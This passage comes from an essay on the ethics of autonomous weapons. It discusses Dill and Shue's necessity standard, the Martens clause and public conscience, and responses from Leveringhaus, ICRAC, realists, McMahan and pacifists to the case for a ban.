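Necessity would still restrict how commanders use the weapons. Suppose that 100 soldiers hold a bridge and would retreat after losing 20. A swarm that attacks every soldier it recognises might kill all 100 before anyone could stop it, and 80 of those deaths would have been unnecessary. A commander would therefore need to limit how long the swarm operates, how many people it may kill and when it must return. Dill and Shue say deciding how many deaths are necessary takes practical judgment, so the commander could not leave that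 decision to the machine.

A critic can object that necessity is too flexible a standard to restrain anyone. Generals in the First World War believed that attrition was necessary, and a commander could say the same about a swarm. Dill and Shue would call this a mistake of fact, and they name trench warfare as an example of killing that achieved little. But usually only the army concerned has the information needed to detect the mistake.

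Dill and Shue's proposal allows a ban on autonomous weapons but doesn't require one. They hold that the law must leave armies at least one way to win, but not every way. Armies can win without autonomous weapons, so states could ban these weapons if they increased killing overall. A ban might put a weaker country at a disadvantage, but Dill and Shue think no state has a right to an equal chance of winning. On the evidence so far, their approach supports rules on how autonomous weapons are used.

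Realists should find this the easiest of the four foundations to accept, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a war is just. They might still resist the limit on aims, since governments fight for political goals, which may include overthrowing a regime as well as defeating its army. McMahan could accept the proposal as law, because he also judges laws of war by their effects. He could not accept it as an account of what soldiers may rightly do, because it would let an aggressor's machines kill defenders who have done nothing wrong. A pacifist like Moses could welcome rules that reduce killing without approving of the killing that remains.

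### Public conscience

Many people are horrified by the idea of killer robots before hearing any argument, and the Martens clause gives that reaction a place in international law. The clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at The Hague in 1899, covers cases that no treaty addresses. Under it, people in war remain protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats it.

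Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens clause. Some read it only as a reminder that custom still binds states on matters treaties don't cover. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, and a few think that public conscience can make a weapon illegal by itself. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance. If horror at nuclear weapons was not enough to ban them outright, horror at autonomous weapons probably isn't either. Campaigners have a better case when they use the clause to argue for a treaty.

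ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the committee published without endorsing, takes that approach. It concedes that a ban can't be derived from just war theory or existing law, because arguments about distinction and proportionality lead at most to regulation. It argues that campaigners should instead declare a new principle of human control and use an "almost universal repugnance" to drive their movement. The proposed ban would cover autonomous violence against property and other machines as well as people, except for automatic guns that defend people against incoming missiles.

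Leveringhaus doubts that disgust can justify a ban. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus replies that a thing can be repugnant without deserving a legal ban. He also warns against relying on a "Yuck" factor, since people are often disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by serious wrongs. High-altitude bombing rarely provokes the same reaction, although the crew never see the people they kill.

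Supporters of a ban can answer, as Sparrow does at the end of his argument from respect, that the law sometimes protects a shared feeling without proof that it is correct. Leveringhaus himself thinks the intuition is partly right, because a soldier can change his mind about killing until the last moment, and an autonomous weapon removes that chance. He thinks saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, but he asks defenders of the weapons to show that they really would save those lives. He also gives reasons for caution that don't depend on disgust. An army may be unable to switch off a submerged weapon when a war ends, and sending unpredictable machines into populated areas is usually reckless.

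Public conscience is also hard to measure. Joseph (2025), in *Lethal Algorithms*, cites a count by Automated Decision Research in which 129 of 195 states supported negotiating binding rules, 12 opposed it and 54 had not declared a position. But a government's position may differ from its citizens' views, and a state can support negotiations without wanting a ban. If revulsion fades, as Simpson and Müller expect, campaigners who rely on it have a reason to seek a ban soon.

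Revulsion mainly concerns machines killing people, so it best supports a ban on weapons that target people. Few people are likely to feel it about an autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines, even though the crews would die too. The ICRAC essay calls for a broader ban, which also depends on the essay's argument that machines fighting machines could start wars nobody intended.

Realists can treat public anger as a reason not to use a weapon, but they would expect a government facing defeat to use it anyway. For a revisionist such as McMahan, public revulsion could be useful, as the taboo on gas is. Pacifists have more reason to hesitate to appeal to revulsion, because a campaign that calls machines uniquely repugnant may leave people more comfortable with human soldiers fighting.
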